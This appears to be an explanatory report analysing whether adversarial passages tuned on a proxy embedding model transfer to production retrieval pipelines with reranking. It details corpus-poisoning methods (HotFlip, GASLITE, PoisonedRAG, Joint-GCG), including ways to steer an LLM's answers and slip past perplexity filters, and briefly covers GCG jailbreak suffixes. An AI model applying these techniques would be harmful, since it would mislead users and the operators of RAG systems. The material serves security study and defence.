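# Do adversarial texts optimised on a local proxy model work against production retrieval pipelines with reranking?

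## How retrieval pipelines work and where an attacker's text enters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Businesses use RAG for shopping assistants, customer support and questions about internal files, partly because they can update the documents without retraining the model. However, anyone who can add or edit a text in the searched collection, including an outsider, can try to influence the search results or the answer. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. An adversarial passage is a text written or altered to rank higher than it should or to steer the answer.

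Attackers usually cannot see the models behind the search, but they can download a free model of a similar kind, tune the passage until it scores well there, and hope that it also works on the real pipeline. The downloaded model is the proxy model (papers also say "surrogate"), and the pipeline under attack is the target system. Transfer means that a text optimised only on the proxy also works on the target. The likelihood of transfer depends a good deal on what happens to a document between upload and answer.

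### Chunking and the first search

A RAG system usually splits documents into short chunks and ranks each chunk separately. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's hosted search service, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens shared with the next chunk. AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge bases*, which covers Amazon's Bedrock service, gives a default of about 300 tokens, with sentences kept whole. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) described a system for searching the clinical guidelines of NICE, the UK health body. They split 300 guidelines at their headings, divided any piece above 600 tokens and merged pieces below 200. The guidelines average 9,611 words and produced 10,195 chunks in total.

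When a query arrives, the first stage has to find a few dozen candidates among all those chunks quickly. The older way is to match words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a chunk $d$ for a query made of words $q_1, q_2, \dots$ as

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\,\frac{f(q_i,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(q_i,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, IDF is a weight that grows with the word's rarity in the collection, and $|d|/\text{avgdl}$ is the chunk's length divided by the average. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repeating the word stops raising the score, and $b$ controls how heavily length counts against a chunk. The formula contains no learned model, so an attacker needs no proxy for it. The only unknowns are the constants and the collection's word statistics.

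The newer way is a dense retriever, also called a bi-encoder or embedding model. It turns the query and the chunk into two separate lists of numbers (vectors) and compares them with a dot product:

$$s(q,d)=f(q)\cdot f(d)=\sum_i f(q)_i\, f(d)_i$$

If every vector has length one, as in the NICE system, the dot product of the query and document vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. The vector $f(d)$ does not depend on the query, so the system can compute it once and store it. OpenAI illustrates the difference from word matching with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the lunar landing of July 1969 has no word overlap with the query but a cosine similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has 40% word overlap but a cosine similarity of only 28%.

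Many systems run both searches and merge the two lists, which is hybrid search. A common way to merge is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the raw scores and adds up ranks:

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_m \frac{w_m}{k+\text{rank}_m(d)}$$

The sum runs over the searches $m$, each with a weight $w_m$, and $k$ is a constant. With equal weights of 1 and $k=60$, a usual choice, a chunk that comes first in the vector search but does not appear in the word search scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A chunk that comes tenth in both searches scores 2/70, or about 0.029, and so ranks higher. An adversarial passage that comes first in the vector search alone can therefore lose that place in hybrid search.

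### Reranking and the answer

The second stage takes the candidates and reorders them with a slower, more accurate model. Most often this is a cross-encoder reranker, which reads query and chunk together as one text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 survey of fast decision models, gives a formula that amounts to this:

$$s(q,d)=W\cdot \text{Enc}(q,d)_0+b$$

$\text{Enc}(q,d)_0$ is the vector that the model produces at the first position after reading the joined text, and $W$ and $b$ turn it into a single number. Every word of the query can interact with every word of the chunk, which is not possible when their vectors are computed separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this requires a full pass through the model for each pair. The NICE collection would need 10,195 passes per query without a first stage, but 50 if the first stage returned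 50 candidates.

An LLM reranker is a general language model with a prompt that asks it to judge the candidates. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) distinguishes pointwise reranking (a score for each chunk alone), pairwise (which of two is better) and listwise. *InsertRank* (2025) writes the listwise form as a mapping from the query and all candidates to an ordering:

$$(q, d_1, \dots, d_n)\to (r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

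A listwise reranker ranks the retrieved chunks together instead of scoring each one separately. An adversarial passage's rank therefore depends on the other chunks in the list, which the attacker does not choose.

On ordinary queries, reranking mostly changes the order near the top. Lewis and colleagues tested 7,901 synthetic questions, each with one correct chunk. Their hybrid search put that chunk first for 69.9% of questions, and a commercial reranker raised this to 81.0%. The share with the correct chunk anywhere in the top ten rose only from 98.9% to 99.1%. So a reranker matters most when the system passes on only a handful of chunks. Many systems do this. An example in the documentation for RubyLLM, an open-source programming library, retrieves 50 candidates and keeps five. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) narrows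 20 candidates to five, while the sample pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style overview, starts from 200.

The surviving chunks then go into the language model's prompt along with the question. The NICE system passes on ten, and its prompt forbids the model to use anything else. This rule is meant to stop the model from making things up, but it also gives an adversarial passage among the ten the same authority as a real guideline.

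### What deployed systems offer

The large providers all sell some version of this pipeline. Four documents cover the stages after chunking: AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation*, Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search*, Google Cloud's *Improve search and RAG quality with ranking API* and the data company Snowflake's description of its Cortex Search product.

| Provider | First stage | Reranking | Results returned |
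|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vector search, with adjustable weights for a hybrid | Choice of ranker, including an automatic setting | 10 by default, at most 50 |
| AWS | Vector or hybrid; the service decides by default | Optional | Up to 5 by default |
| Microsoft | BM25, vector or hybrid | Optional; top 50 only | Operator decides |
| Google Cloud | Vector search or another search product | Recommended; up to 200 records per request | Operator decides |
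| Snowflake | Vector and keyword search on every query | On every query | Operator decides |

Google also lets customers choose the type of reranker. Google Cloud's *Reranking for RAG Engine on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists a dedicated ranking model that takes under 100 milliseconds and a Gemini-based LLM reranker that takes one to two seconds. Microsoft's *Raising the bar for RAG excellence with Azure AI Search* calls hybrid search with a reranker "table stakes" for RAG applications. Microsoft charges for its reranker, so that claim is partly a sales pitch, but the other providers' products also suggest that this setup is standard. None of this shows how many customers turn on the optional stages.

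Few operators disclose their full configuration, and some probably could not. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, which covers an interface scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, named the embedding model but left the ranker on "auto", which lets OpenAI choose it. Google's default setting always uses the newest ranking model. Microsoft warns that updates to its ranking models can shift scores. An operator who accepts such defaults may not know which model ranked a given set of results, and an attacker outside the company knows even less.

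### What the attacker can see and do

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model that fits the question well. The attacker can insert or modify a limited number of documents but cannot change the retriever, the reranker or the language model. The attacker also does not control what users ask or know the exact chunk settings. In the main version, the attacker has open models "of the same architecture family as the victim" and optimises the text on them. In the fallback version, the attacker has no such models but can send text to the reranker and see its scores.

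The same-family assumption is generous, because someone attacking a service with an undisclosed ranker has no direct way to check its family. The fallback is more plausible than it sounds. Google's ranking API accepts any query and any set of texts from an account holder, and AWS's *Use a reranker model in Amazon Bedrock* describes a similar direct call that returns a relevance score for each document. An attacker who correctly guesses which commercial reranker a target system uses could buy scores from the same model without querying the target.

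White-box access means access to a model's weights and gradients, and black-box means the attacker has neither. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on product recommendation by how much access they need. Planting fixed instructions in a document requires no access. Methods that use a second language model to revise the text repeatedly need to see the target's outputs. Methods that use gradients to adjust individual tokens need white-box access. A proxy model lets an attacker use gradient methods without white-box access to the target, because the attacker can compute the gradients on a private copy of a different model.

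The attacker may not know what query the system will run. OpenAI's service can rewrite a request to know the height of the main office building as "primary office building height" before searching. Microsoft's reranking service can generate up to ten variants of a query, and Microsoft says that in its agentic retrieval product, a language model composes subqueries from the whole conversation. A passage tuned to one exact wording therefore has to work for the wording the system uses.

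### Measuring success

The simplest measure is the hit rate at $k$ (HR@k), the share of queries for which an adversarial passage is among the top $k$ results. It doesn't measure what happens afterwards. Yin and colleagues define three yes-or-no indicators for the later stages. Retrieval survival is 1 if the altered document is among the $n$ candidates that go to the reranker. Reranking exposure is 1 if the reranker places it among the $k$ documents that go to the language model. Generation success is 1 if the name of the attacker's product appears in the answer. In their pipeline $n$ is 10 and $k$ is 5, so a document that the reranker ranks sixth has survived retrieval but doesn't reach the language model.

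Averaged over many queries, the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{passed on}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{answer changed}\mid\text{passed on})$$

To use invented figures, if an adversarial passage is retrieved for 90% of queries, survives reranking in 50% of those cases, and changes the answer in 50% of the cases that remain, the attack changes only 22.5% of answers. The survival rate at reranking need not be low, because a reranker scores the candidates afresh and can promote an adversarial passage from a poor position as well as drop it. Even a passage ranked first can fail to change the answer, for example because the other chunks contradict it, or because it is a string of words tuned only to match the query and makes no claim that could alter an answer.

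Papers usually report the final outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The goals differ, so a rate for getting a product mentioned in a list of three recommendations can't be compared with a rate for getting a model to state a particular falsehood.

The test procedure matters as much as the measure. Yin and colleagues point out that earlier work on product recommendation used what they call a frozen context. The experimenter takes a set of documents that already includes the target, swaps in the altered text and gives the set directly to the language model. This assumes that the altered document would keep its place in the search results. An end-to-end evaluation puts the altered document back into the collection, indexes it again and counts a success only if the document passes every stage.

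### Three mismatches

An attacker tunes a passage for similarity on a proxy embedding model, but the target system differs from the proxy in its model, its objective and how it processes text.

Vectors from one embedding model are meaningless in another, and even their lengths vary. The four models that Lewis and colleagues compared produce between 1,024 and 3,072 numbers per text. Transfer only requires the proxy and the target to rank texts in roughly the same order. If the target retrieves 50 candidates, the attacker's passage has to score higher on the target's own model than the chunk that would otherwise have come fiftieth. That chunk's score is lower for a query that few documents answer well.

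The proxy scores how similar a passage is to the query, while the reranker scores how well it answers the query. A passage can be very similar to a question without answering it. Google Cloud makes the same distinction between embeddings, which measure similarity, and its ranking scores, which rate how well a document answers the query. Microsoft reserves its top score of 4 for documents that answer the question completely. Nie and colleagues therefore expect rerankers to favour coherent passages that contain an answer and to mark down text that is merely similar to the query. The attacker would face this problem even with an exact copy of the target's embedding model.

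Processing is the least glamorous of the three. Many attacks optimise a whole document, but the target system scores chunks. Nie and colleagues measure the damage with a signal retention rate, which divides the similarity of the best chunk by the similarity of the full document $D$:

$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c\in D} s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

A value near 1 means that at least one chunk kept the full effect, and a low value means that the cuts left no chunk with much of it. With OpenAI's defaults, each chunk overlaps the next by 400 tokens, so any passage up to that length survives whole in at least one chunk. The NICE system overlaps by only 50 tokens when it divides a long section, so a cut is more likely to split a tuned passage. Rerankers can shorten the text further. Google's models drop whatever exceeds 512 or 1,024 tokens per record, depending on the version, and Microsoft's scores a condensed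 version of each document. A short passage uploaded as its own file largely avoids these problems, but an edit to a long existing page does not.

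## How attack text is optimised on a proxy model

An attacker who has downloaded an embedding model can score any passage on it, but still has to find one that scores well. Random trial won't find one, because each position can hold any of about 30,000 tokens and even a 50-token passage has far too many versions to test. Most attacks therefore choose which tokens to swap using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score.

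Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues developed this technique in *HotFlip* (2017) to make a news classifier fail by changing single characters. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues adapted it to search.

### The token-swap search

Zhong and colleagues start from a set of example queries and group similar ones with k-means clustering, a standard way to sort vectors into a chosen number of groups. Each group $Q$ gets one adversarial passage $a$, and the goal is the highest mean similarity between that passage and the group's queries:

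$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} f(q)\cdot f(a)$$

The search begins with an ordinary passage, picked at random from the collection and set to 50 tokens. Each step picks one position at random. Inside the model, every token $t$ has an input vector $e_t$, and the gradient $g$ of the mean similarity with respect to that vector gives a first-order estimate of what would happen if another token $t'$ took its place:

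$$\Delta(t\to t')\approx (e_{t'}-e_t)\cdot g$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model produce $g$. A single multiplication then gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary, whereas a naive search would run the model once per token.

The estimate is rough because it is a linear approximation, while swapping a token changes the passage in a discrete jump. Zhong and colleagues therefore take the 100 tokens with the best estimates, try each one in the passage, compute the true score, and keep the best one if it scores higher than the current passage. They run 5,000 steps, so they compute up to 500,000 true scores per passage.

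This example of one token swap uses invented numbers and two-dimensional vectors. The passage has a mean similarity of 1.20, the current token's vector is (0.1, 0.3) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2).

| Candidate token | Input vector | Estimated change | Estimated score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, −0.1) | +0.40 | 1.60 | 1.31 |
| B | (0.5, −0.8) | +0.38 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| C | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.12 | 1.08 | not tested |

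For A, the difference between the vectors is (0.8, −0.4), and its dot product with the gradient is 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40. The estimate ranks A first. A and B then get an exact test, but C does not. The test shows that B is better than A, so B goes into the passage.

Much of the computing time goes on comparing the passage with each query separately. A single dot product with the average query vector gives the same result as averaging the separate dot products. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, combined this shortcut with batch processing and cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. Generating 50 passages now takes about 12 hours on one graphics card instead of more than a week.

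### Results with full access

In a white-box test, the attacker tunes the passage on the same model that runs the search. White-box results are the baseline for measuring every loss in the later stages. The usual benchmark is Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries with 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The attacker tunes on one set of queries, and the test uses 3,452 others. The table gives HR@20, in percent, for 50 adversarial passages.

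| Embedding model | Zhong and colleagues | Li and colleagues, same code | Li and colleagues, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-ms | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 |
| DPR-mul | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 |
| DPR-nq | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

Contriever was trained on unlabelled text, and Contriever-ms is the same model after further training on MS MARCO, a large set of Bing queries. The other three were trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages, which for DPR-nq came from NQ itself. The attack nearly always works on Contriever but usually fails on DPR-nq, even when the attacker has complete access to the model. One group's figure for DPR-nq is more than twice the other's, but Li and colleagues ran the original code with 50 passages only once, so chance may explain part of the gap. The attack succeeds more often with more passages,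 and with 500, less than 0.02% of the collection, Zhong and colleagues reached at least half of the test queries on every model in the table.

Contriever is an easy target largely because it scores passages with a plain dot product, which depends on the length of the passage's vector as well as its direction. A passage with a very long vector can therefore score well on queries it barely resembles. In a variant of the attack that used no queries, Li and colleagues measured an average vector length of 8.51 for adversarial passages on Contriever, against 1.69 for ordinary ones. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length at 1.75, HR@20 fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and with cosine similarity, which ignores length, it fell to zero. They seem to have tuned the passages without the cap, so these results show that the attack relied on vector length, but not that cosine similarity is safe. Still, the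 99% figure is a poor guide to systems like the NICE one, in which every vector has length one.

The published baselines may also overstate how well the attack works. An attacker can only upload text, and some token sequences become different tokens when they are written out as text and split again. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, point out that Zhong and colleagues assumed control over the tokens themselves. Ben-Tov and Sharif reran that attack with real text, a fixed message at the front and a single known query as the target. On E5, a popular free embedding model, the passage reached the top ten for only 35% of queries, compared with 59% when they just added the query to the message.

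The attack needs example queries, but they don't have to be real. Li and colleagues instead clustered the collection's passages and optimised the attack text towards the average passage vector. On both Contriever models, adversarial passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection were enough for an HR@20 above 80% on two smaller collections. One of these has 8,674 documents, so 0.01% is about one passage. The same approach had little effect on the DPR models.

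### Adding a message

Passages from the basic search rank highly but contain no useful information. When Zhong and colleagues kept a piece of misinformation unchanged at the start and tuned only the rest, HR@20 on Contriever with ten passages fell from 98.1% to 59.6%.

Ben-Tov and Sharif designed their attack, GASLITE, for this setting. The passage is a fixed message followed by a tuned "trigger" of 100 tokens. Their derivation also shows what the mean-similarity objective leaves out. What the attacker wants is for the passage to beat, for each query, the score $\epsilon_q$ of the passage that currently comes $k$th:

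$$\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\left[f(q)\cdot f(a)>\epsilon_q\right]$$

The attacker cannot see the collection and so does not know the cut-off similarity $\epsilon_q$ for any query. Ben-Tov and Sharif, like Zhong and colleagues, therefore maximise mean similarity instead of the number of queries won. A gain in similarity then counts the same whether the query is already won or just below the cut-off. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests the two measures rose closely together, so little seems to be lost when the proxy is an exact copy of the target model.

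GASLITE improves the search in three ways. It averages the gradient over 50 random variants of the trigger, which makes the estimate less erratic. It changes up to 20 positions per step instead of one. It also discards any candidate whose tokens would change when converted to text and back. In a test on E5 with one passage and known queries, the full method reached the top ten for 85% of queries. That fell to 74% without the conversion check and 71% without gradient averaging.

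Ben-Tov and Sharif then attacked nine models on MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages in three tests. The attacker knew the exact query in the first, only the subject of the queries (a particular brand or place, for example) in the second, and only a sample of general queries in the third. In the second and third tests, they measured success on queries the attacker had not seen. The table shows HR@10, in percent, for six of the models.

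| Model | Scoring | Exact query, 1 passage | Known subject, 10 passages | Any query, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100 | 100 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-ms | Dot product | 100 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| E5 | Cosine | 100 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 100 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 100 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 100 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

First-stage vector search does nothing to stop an attacker who has the exact query, white-box access and a strong optimiser. The middle column is closer to a real attack, and its results depend heavily on the choice of model. The E5 results show that cosine scoring doesn't prevent the attack.

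To test whether the text search or the model limits the attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect optimiser by placing a vector exactly at the centre of each query group, without finding text that produces it. For attacks against any query, this would raise the result on MiniLM only from 0.9% to 1.3%. A better text search would therefore gain almost nothing on MiniLM with this objective and number of passages, because one vector cannot be close to many different queries at once. On E5, the perfect optimiser would raise the result from 9.5% to 47.1%, so a better text search could still help a lot.

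The standard version of GASLITE produces text that a perplexity filter can catch. An optional variant subtracts a penalty for perplexity from the objective:

$$\bar f(Q)\cdot f(a)-\alpha\log \text{PPL}(a)$$

Here $\bar f(Q)$ is the average query vector, $\text{PPL}(a)$ is the passage's perplexity (how improbable its text is) under GPT-2, a small older language model, and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The variant also restricts candidates to the 1% of tokens that GPT-2 rates most likely. On E5, it kept most of its success after a filter removed every passage whose perplexity exceeded the highest found among ordinary passages. Its text is roughly grammatical but rambling, and often makes no sense as a whole.

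The proxy in GASLITE is one embedding model and some sample queries, plus GPT-2 in the fluent variant. It has no document collection, chunking, keyword search, reranker or answering model.

### Changing the answer as well as the ranking

To steer the answer too, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) builds each text from two parts, $P=S\oplus I$, where $\oplus$ joins them end to end. To change the answer, a language model writes $I$ as a plausible passage of about 30 words that supports the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker then tests $I$ by giving it alone to a language model as context, and asks for a new version if the model doesn't return the chosen answer. One to three attempts were enough on average.

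The part $S$ is meant to get the text retrieved. With white-box access, the attacker starts with the question as $S$ and edits it with HotFlip to maximise the similarity between the whole text and the question. Without that access, the attacker uses the question unchanged as $S$.

Zou and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions from NQ with Contriever. They added five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions for which the response contains the attacker's chosen answer.

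| Text added | Share of retrieved passages that are adversarial | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text tuned for retrieval only | 99% | 1% |
| Answer part only | 48% | 69% |
| Question plus answer part | 96% | 97% |
| Tuned part plus answer part | 100% | 97% |

Text optimised only for similarity fills the search results but changes almost no answers. Using gradients also adds nothing to the final result, because copying the question works just as well. Copying needs no proxy for the retriever, so in principle nothing has to transfer between embedding models. However, the attacker must know the question, which GASLITE's known-subject attack doesn't require.

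The 97% also depends on the number of poisoned texts. With five competing for five places, the language model receives almost nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. PoisonedRAG's proxy consists of a language model for checking the answer part and, in the white-box version, the target's own retriever. The check gives the language model no other documents, so it doesn't test whether the answer part still works alongside competing passages.

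*Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes that competition. It adds only one text per question, starting from PoisonedRAG's version, which contains a copy of the question, and tunes 32 extra tokens at the front. Even without tuning, such a text changes about half the answers on MS MARCO, so the rule about outnumbering is probably too strict. That rate is still far below the roughly 90% that PoisonedRAG achieves with five texts.

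The tuning uses GCG, a relative of HotFlip for language models, in which the score is how likely the model is to produce the wanted answer. Wang and colleagues combine the gradients of the retriever and of the answering model (the generator). Since the two split text into different tokens, they first have to translate one gradient into the other's vocabulary. They train a small network on the tokens that both models share, and line up the rest character by character. The combined gradient is then a weighted sum:

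$$G=(1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{gen}}+\alpha\,G_{\text{ret}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}$$

$D$ is the adversarial passage's lead over the best ordinary passage, divided by the average gap between neighbouring results. As printed, the formula gives the retriever more weight as the lead grows. A weight meant to protect the passage's rank should probably fall as the lead grows, so the formula may have a sign error.

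On NQ, with Contriever-ms as retriever and Meta's Llama 3 8B as generator, tuning on the generator alone pushed the text out of the top five for 28% of questions. ASR, again the share of responses containing the attacker's answer, was 72%. The joint method kept the text in the top five for 99% of questions and raised ASR to 92%. The combined gradient seems to account for only a small part of this gain, since removing it lowered ASR by one point. Leaving the retriever's score out of the exact test of candidates lowered it by five points. The gradient is only used to suggest swaps, so it matters more that the exact test covers both retrieval and generation.

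This proxy is the fullest of the three. It includes white-box copies of the retriever and the generator, plus the documents that the target system actually retrieves. Wang and colleagues also tested replacing those documents with ten per question written by a language model. On MS MARCO, ASR fell from 94% to 62%, compared with 51% for the untuned text. Tuning against the wrong neighbouring documents therefore removed about three quarters of the benefit of tuning, even with exact copies of both models. The text still ranked in the top five every time, so the loss was entirely in the generated answer.

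None of the three proxies contains a reranker, though some newer attacks add one to the objective.

### Why the text comes out unnatural

The basic objective does not reward grammar or meaning. At each step, the search picks a position, looks across the whole vocabulary for a replacement token and keeps it if it raises the similarity score. With 5,000 steps and 50 tokens, each position is visited about 100 times, so little of the original passage is likely to remain. One of Zhong and colleagues' example passages, optimised for a group of basketball questions, does contain the names of a team and a player among unrelated words. But the likelihoods GPT-2 assigned to ten passages optimised this way separated them almost perfectly from ordinary Wikipedia text.

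Requiring natural text also leaves far fewer candidates to search. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried word swaps on a classifier of film reviews, allowing only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. One or two swaps changed the classification of just 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. Newer optimisers get better results under such constraints. Wang and colleagues limited perplexity and still raised the attack success rate on MS MARCO from 49% to 73% in half the usual number of steps, using Contriever-ms and the Qwen2 7B generator.

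Unconstrained text should therefore do badly at several later stages. Its high score depends on how one model combines a particular sequence of tokens, and an embedding model trained differently need not combine them the same way. Chunking can also split the sequence, word search rewards only the few tokens that match the query, and a reranker should score the text low because it contains no answer. A fluency penalty helps the text pass perplexity filters, but the result still rambles without answering the query. PoisonedRAG's text, which copies the question and then makes a readable false claim, should do much better at all these stages if the attacker has guessed the question.

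## Transfer from one embedding model to another

To succeed on the target, a passage tuned on a proxy has to beat the target's own cutoff for the query, $\epsilon_q$. Part of the passage's score needs no tuning, because a text on the right subject already resembles the query. Write $a_0$ for the passage before tuning, $a$ for the passage afterwards and $s_T$ for the target's similarity score. The attack works on a query $q$ when

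$$s_T(q,a_0)+\Delta_T>\epsilon_q,\qquad \Delta_T=s_T(q,a)-s_T(q,a_0)$$

Here $\Delta_T$ is the change that tuning makes to the target's score. The attacker needs a proxy only for $\Delta_T$. Most published transfer rates count successes without separating the two terms, so a high rate can mean either that the tuning transferred or that the text would have succeeded without it.

### When a gain on the proxy carries over

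Suppose someone makes many random edits to a passage and records how each one changes the score on both models. If the two sets of changes have correlation $\rho$, with standard deviations $\sigma_P$ on the proxy and $\sigma_T$ on the target, the best straight-line prediction of the target's change is

$$\Delta_T\approx\rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_P}\,\Delta_P$$

With a correlation of 1 and equal spreads, the whole gain carries over. With a correlation of 0.1, only a tenth of it does.

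Gains from a long search on the proxy probably won't fully carry over to another embedding model. Embedding models are both trained to match questions with relevant passages, so two of them should agree fairly well on ordinary text, but not on the unnatural strings that an unconstrained search produces. The search also keeps whichever edits score best on the proxy, so it accumulates edits that help only because of that model's quirks.

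The following figures are invented. The target returns 20 passages, and the twentieth scores 0.70.

| Passage | Proxy score, before and after tuning | Share of gain that carries over | Target score, before and after tuning | In the top 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token string | 0.30 → 0.90 | 10% | 0.25 → 0.31 | No |
| On-topic text, lightly edited | 0.66 → 0.76 | 50% | 0.68 → 0.73 | Yes |
| On-topic text, never edited | 0.70 | – | 0.72 | Yes |

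The token string gains 0.60 on the proxy but only 0.06 on the target, where it remains far below the cutoff. The edited text gains only 0.05 on the target, but that is enough because it started close to the cutoff. The third passage is above the cutoff without any tuning. An experimenter who counted only hits on the target would score the last two the same.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, give a more formal account for retrievers built on large language models. Their attacker wants to hide a document from search, not promote it. They call a retriever precise on a topic if, for a fraction $p_\epsilon$ of off-topic texts, any two texts on the topic are more similar to each other, by a margin $\epsilon$, than an on-topic text is to the off-topic one. They checked this with 240 generated texts on 24 topics. With a margin of 0.1, the fraction for a retriever based on Qwen1.5-7B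 was 99.6% for chemical engineering and 72.6% for comedy films. With a margin of 0.3, the fraction for comedy films fell to zero.

Their theorem covers an edited document $d'$ and the set $X$ of texts on its topic. If tuning pushes the document far enough from the topic on the proxy, the target should also give it a low score, with probability $p_\epsilon$:

$$\max_{x\in X}s_P(d',x)\le\min_{x,y\in X}s_P(x,y)-\epsilon_P\;\Rightarrow\;s_T(d',q)\le\min_{x,y\in X}s_T(x,y)-\epsilon_T$$

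(The printed version has the proxy's similarities on the right-hand side as well, which looks like a misprint.)

The weak step in the proof is the arrow, which treats a document that the proxy places outside the topic as one that really is outside it. The document still contains its original text, with a few odd tokens at the end, and the proof has yet to show that a second model would also place it outside the topic. The fraction $p_\epsilon$ also comes from ordinary off-topic texts, not from texts chosen to mislead a model. The theorem does support the more modest claim that if an edit really changes what a text is about, any good retriever's scores should reflect it.

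### Shared weaknesses and private ones

Researchers have studied transfer for longer in attacks on chatbots. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, the optimiser that Joint-GCG later adapted. They used it to find strings of odd tokens that, when added to the end of a harmful request, make a chatbot comply. Strings tuned on small open models also worked on several commercial chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tried such strings on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Some models, which had been trained on preferences between answers, resisted even strings tuned directly on them.

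Findings from two 2025 papers suggest that an adversarial suffix transfers when it exploits something the two models have in common. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues) found that suffixes transferred more often when they pushed a model further from the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that goes with declining a request. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He) found more transfer between models that represent ordinary prompts in similar ways.

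Different embedding models roughly match in which texts they represent as being on the same subject. An adversarial text that is retrieved because of its subject should therefore transfer better than one that exploits a peculiarity of the proxy.

One such peculiarity is that Contriever scores passages by dot product, which favours long vectors. Li and colleagues measured average vector lengths of 1.69 for ordinary passages and 8.51 for adversarial ones. At those lengths, and with a query vector of length one, an ordinary passage with a cosine of 0.60 gets a dot product of 1.01, and an adversarial passage beats that with a cosine of just 0.12. A target that uses cosine similarity would score the same two passages 0.60 and 0.12, even if its vectors pointed in exactly the same directions as Contriever's.

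A target that uses dot products may not have the same weakness. On Dragon+, a newer dense retriever, the adversarial vectors were only 8% longer than ordinary ones (70.87 against 65.65). But vector length can't fully explain failed transfer, because passages tuned on Dragon+ also did badly on other models.

### Token strings almost never transfer

In the same study, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of the token-swap attack. They tuned sets of 10 and 50 passages on each of seven embedding models, using the training queries from NQ. They then added each set to the NQ collection and searched it with every other model. Most hit rates in the top 20 were 0.0%, and the exceptions were very small. Results were similar with the original code and the faster version, and in a repeat on MS MARCO.

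The seven models include close relatives, such as Contriever and its further-trained version, Contriever-ms. So a shared architecture is not enough for this attack to transfer, and apparently neither is a shared starting point. Li and colleagues suspect that the search depends too heavily on the proxy's gradients, and that the models' token vectors differ too much. The zero hit rates don't rule out partial transfer, however, because a passage that climbed from rank two million to rank 500 on the target would still count as a failure.

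*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the HotFlip token swap with two other ways of writing adversarial passages, all with GTR-base as the proxy. One of these used Vec2Text, a model trained to reconstruct a text from its vector, to produce a text to match the average vector of a group of queries.

DIGA, a genetic algorithm by Wang and colleagues, needs the proxy's scores but not its gradients. It draws its first words from the collection using TF-IDF, which gives distinctive words more weight than common ones. It then recombines and mutates 100 candidate passages over 200 rounds, favouring those closest to the average query vector and replacing the least distinctive words most often.

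The table gives HR@20, in percent, for 50 passages in NFCorpus, a medical collection of about 3,600 documents.

| Method | GTR-base (proxy) | ANCE | DPR-nq | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vec2Text | 38.7 | 9.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| DIGA | 44.3 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

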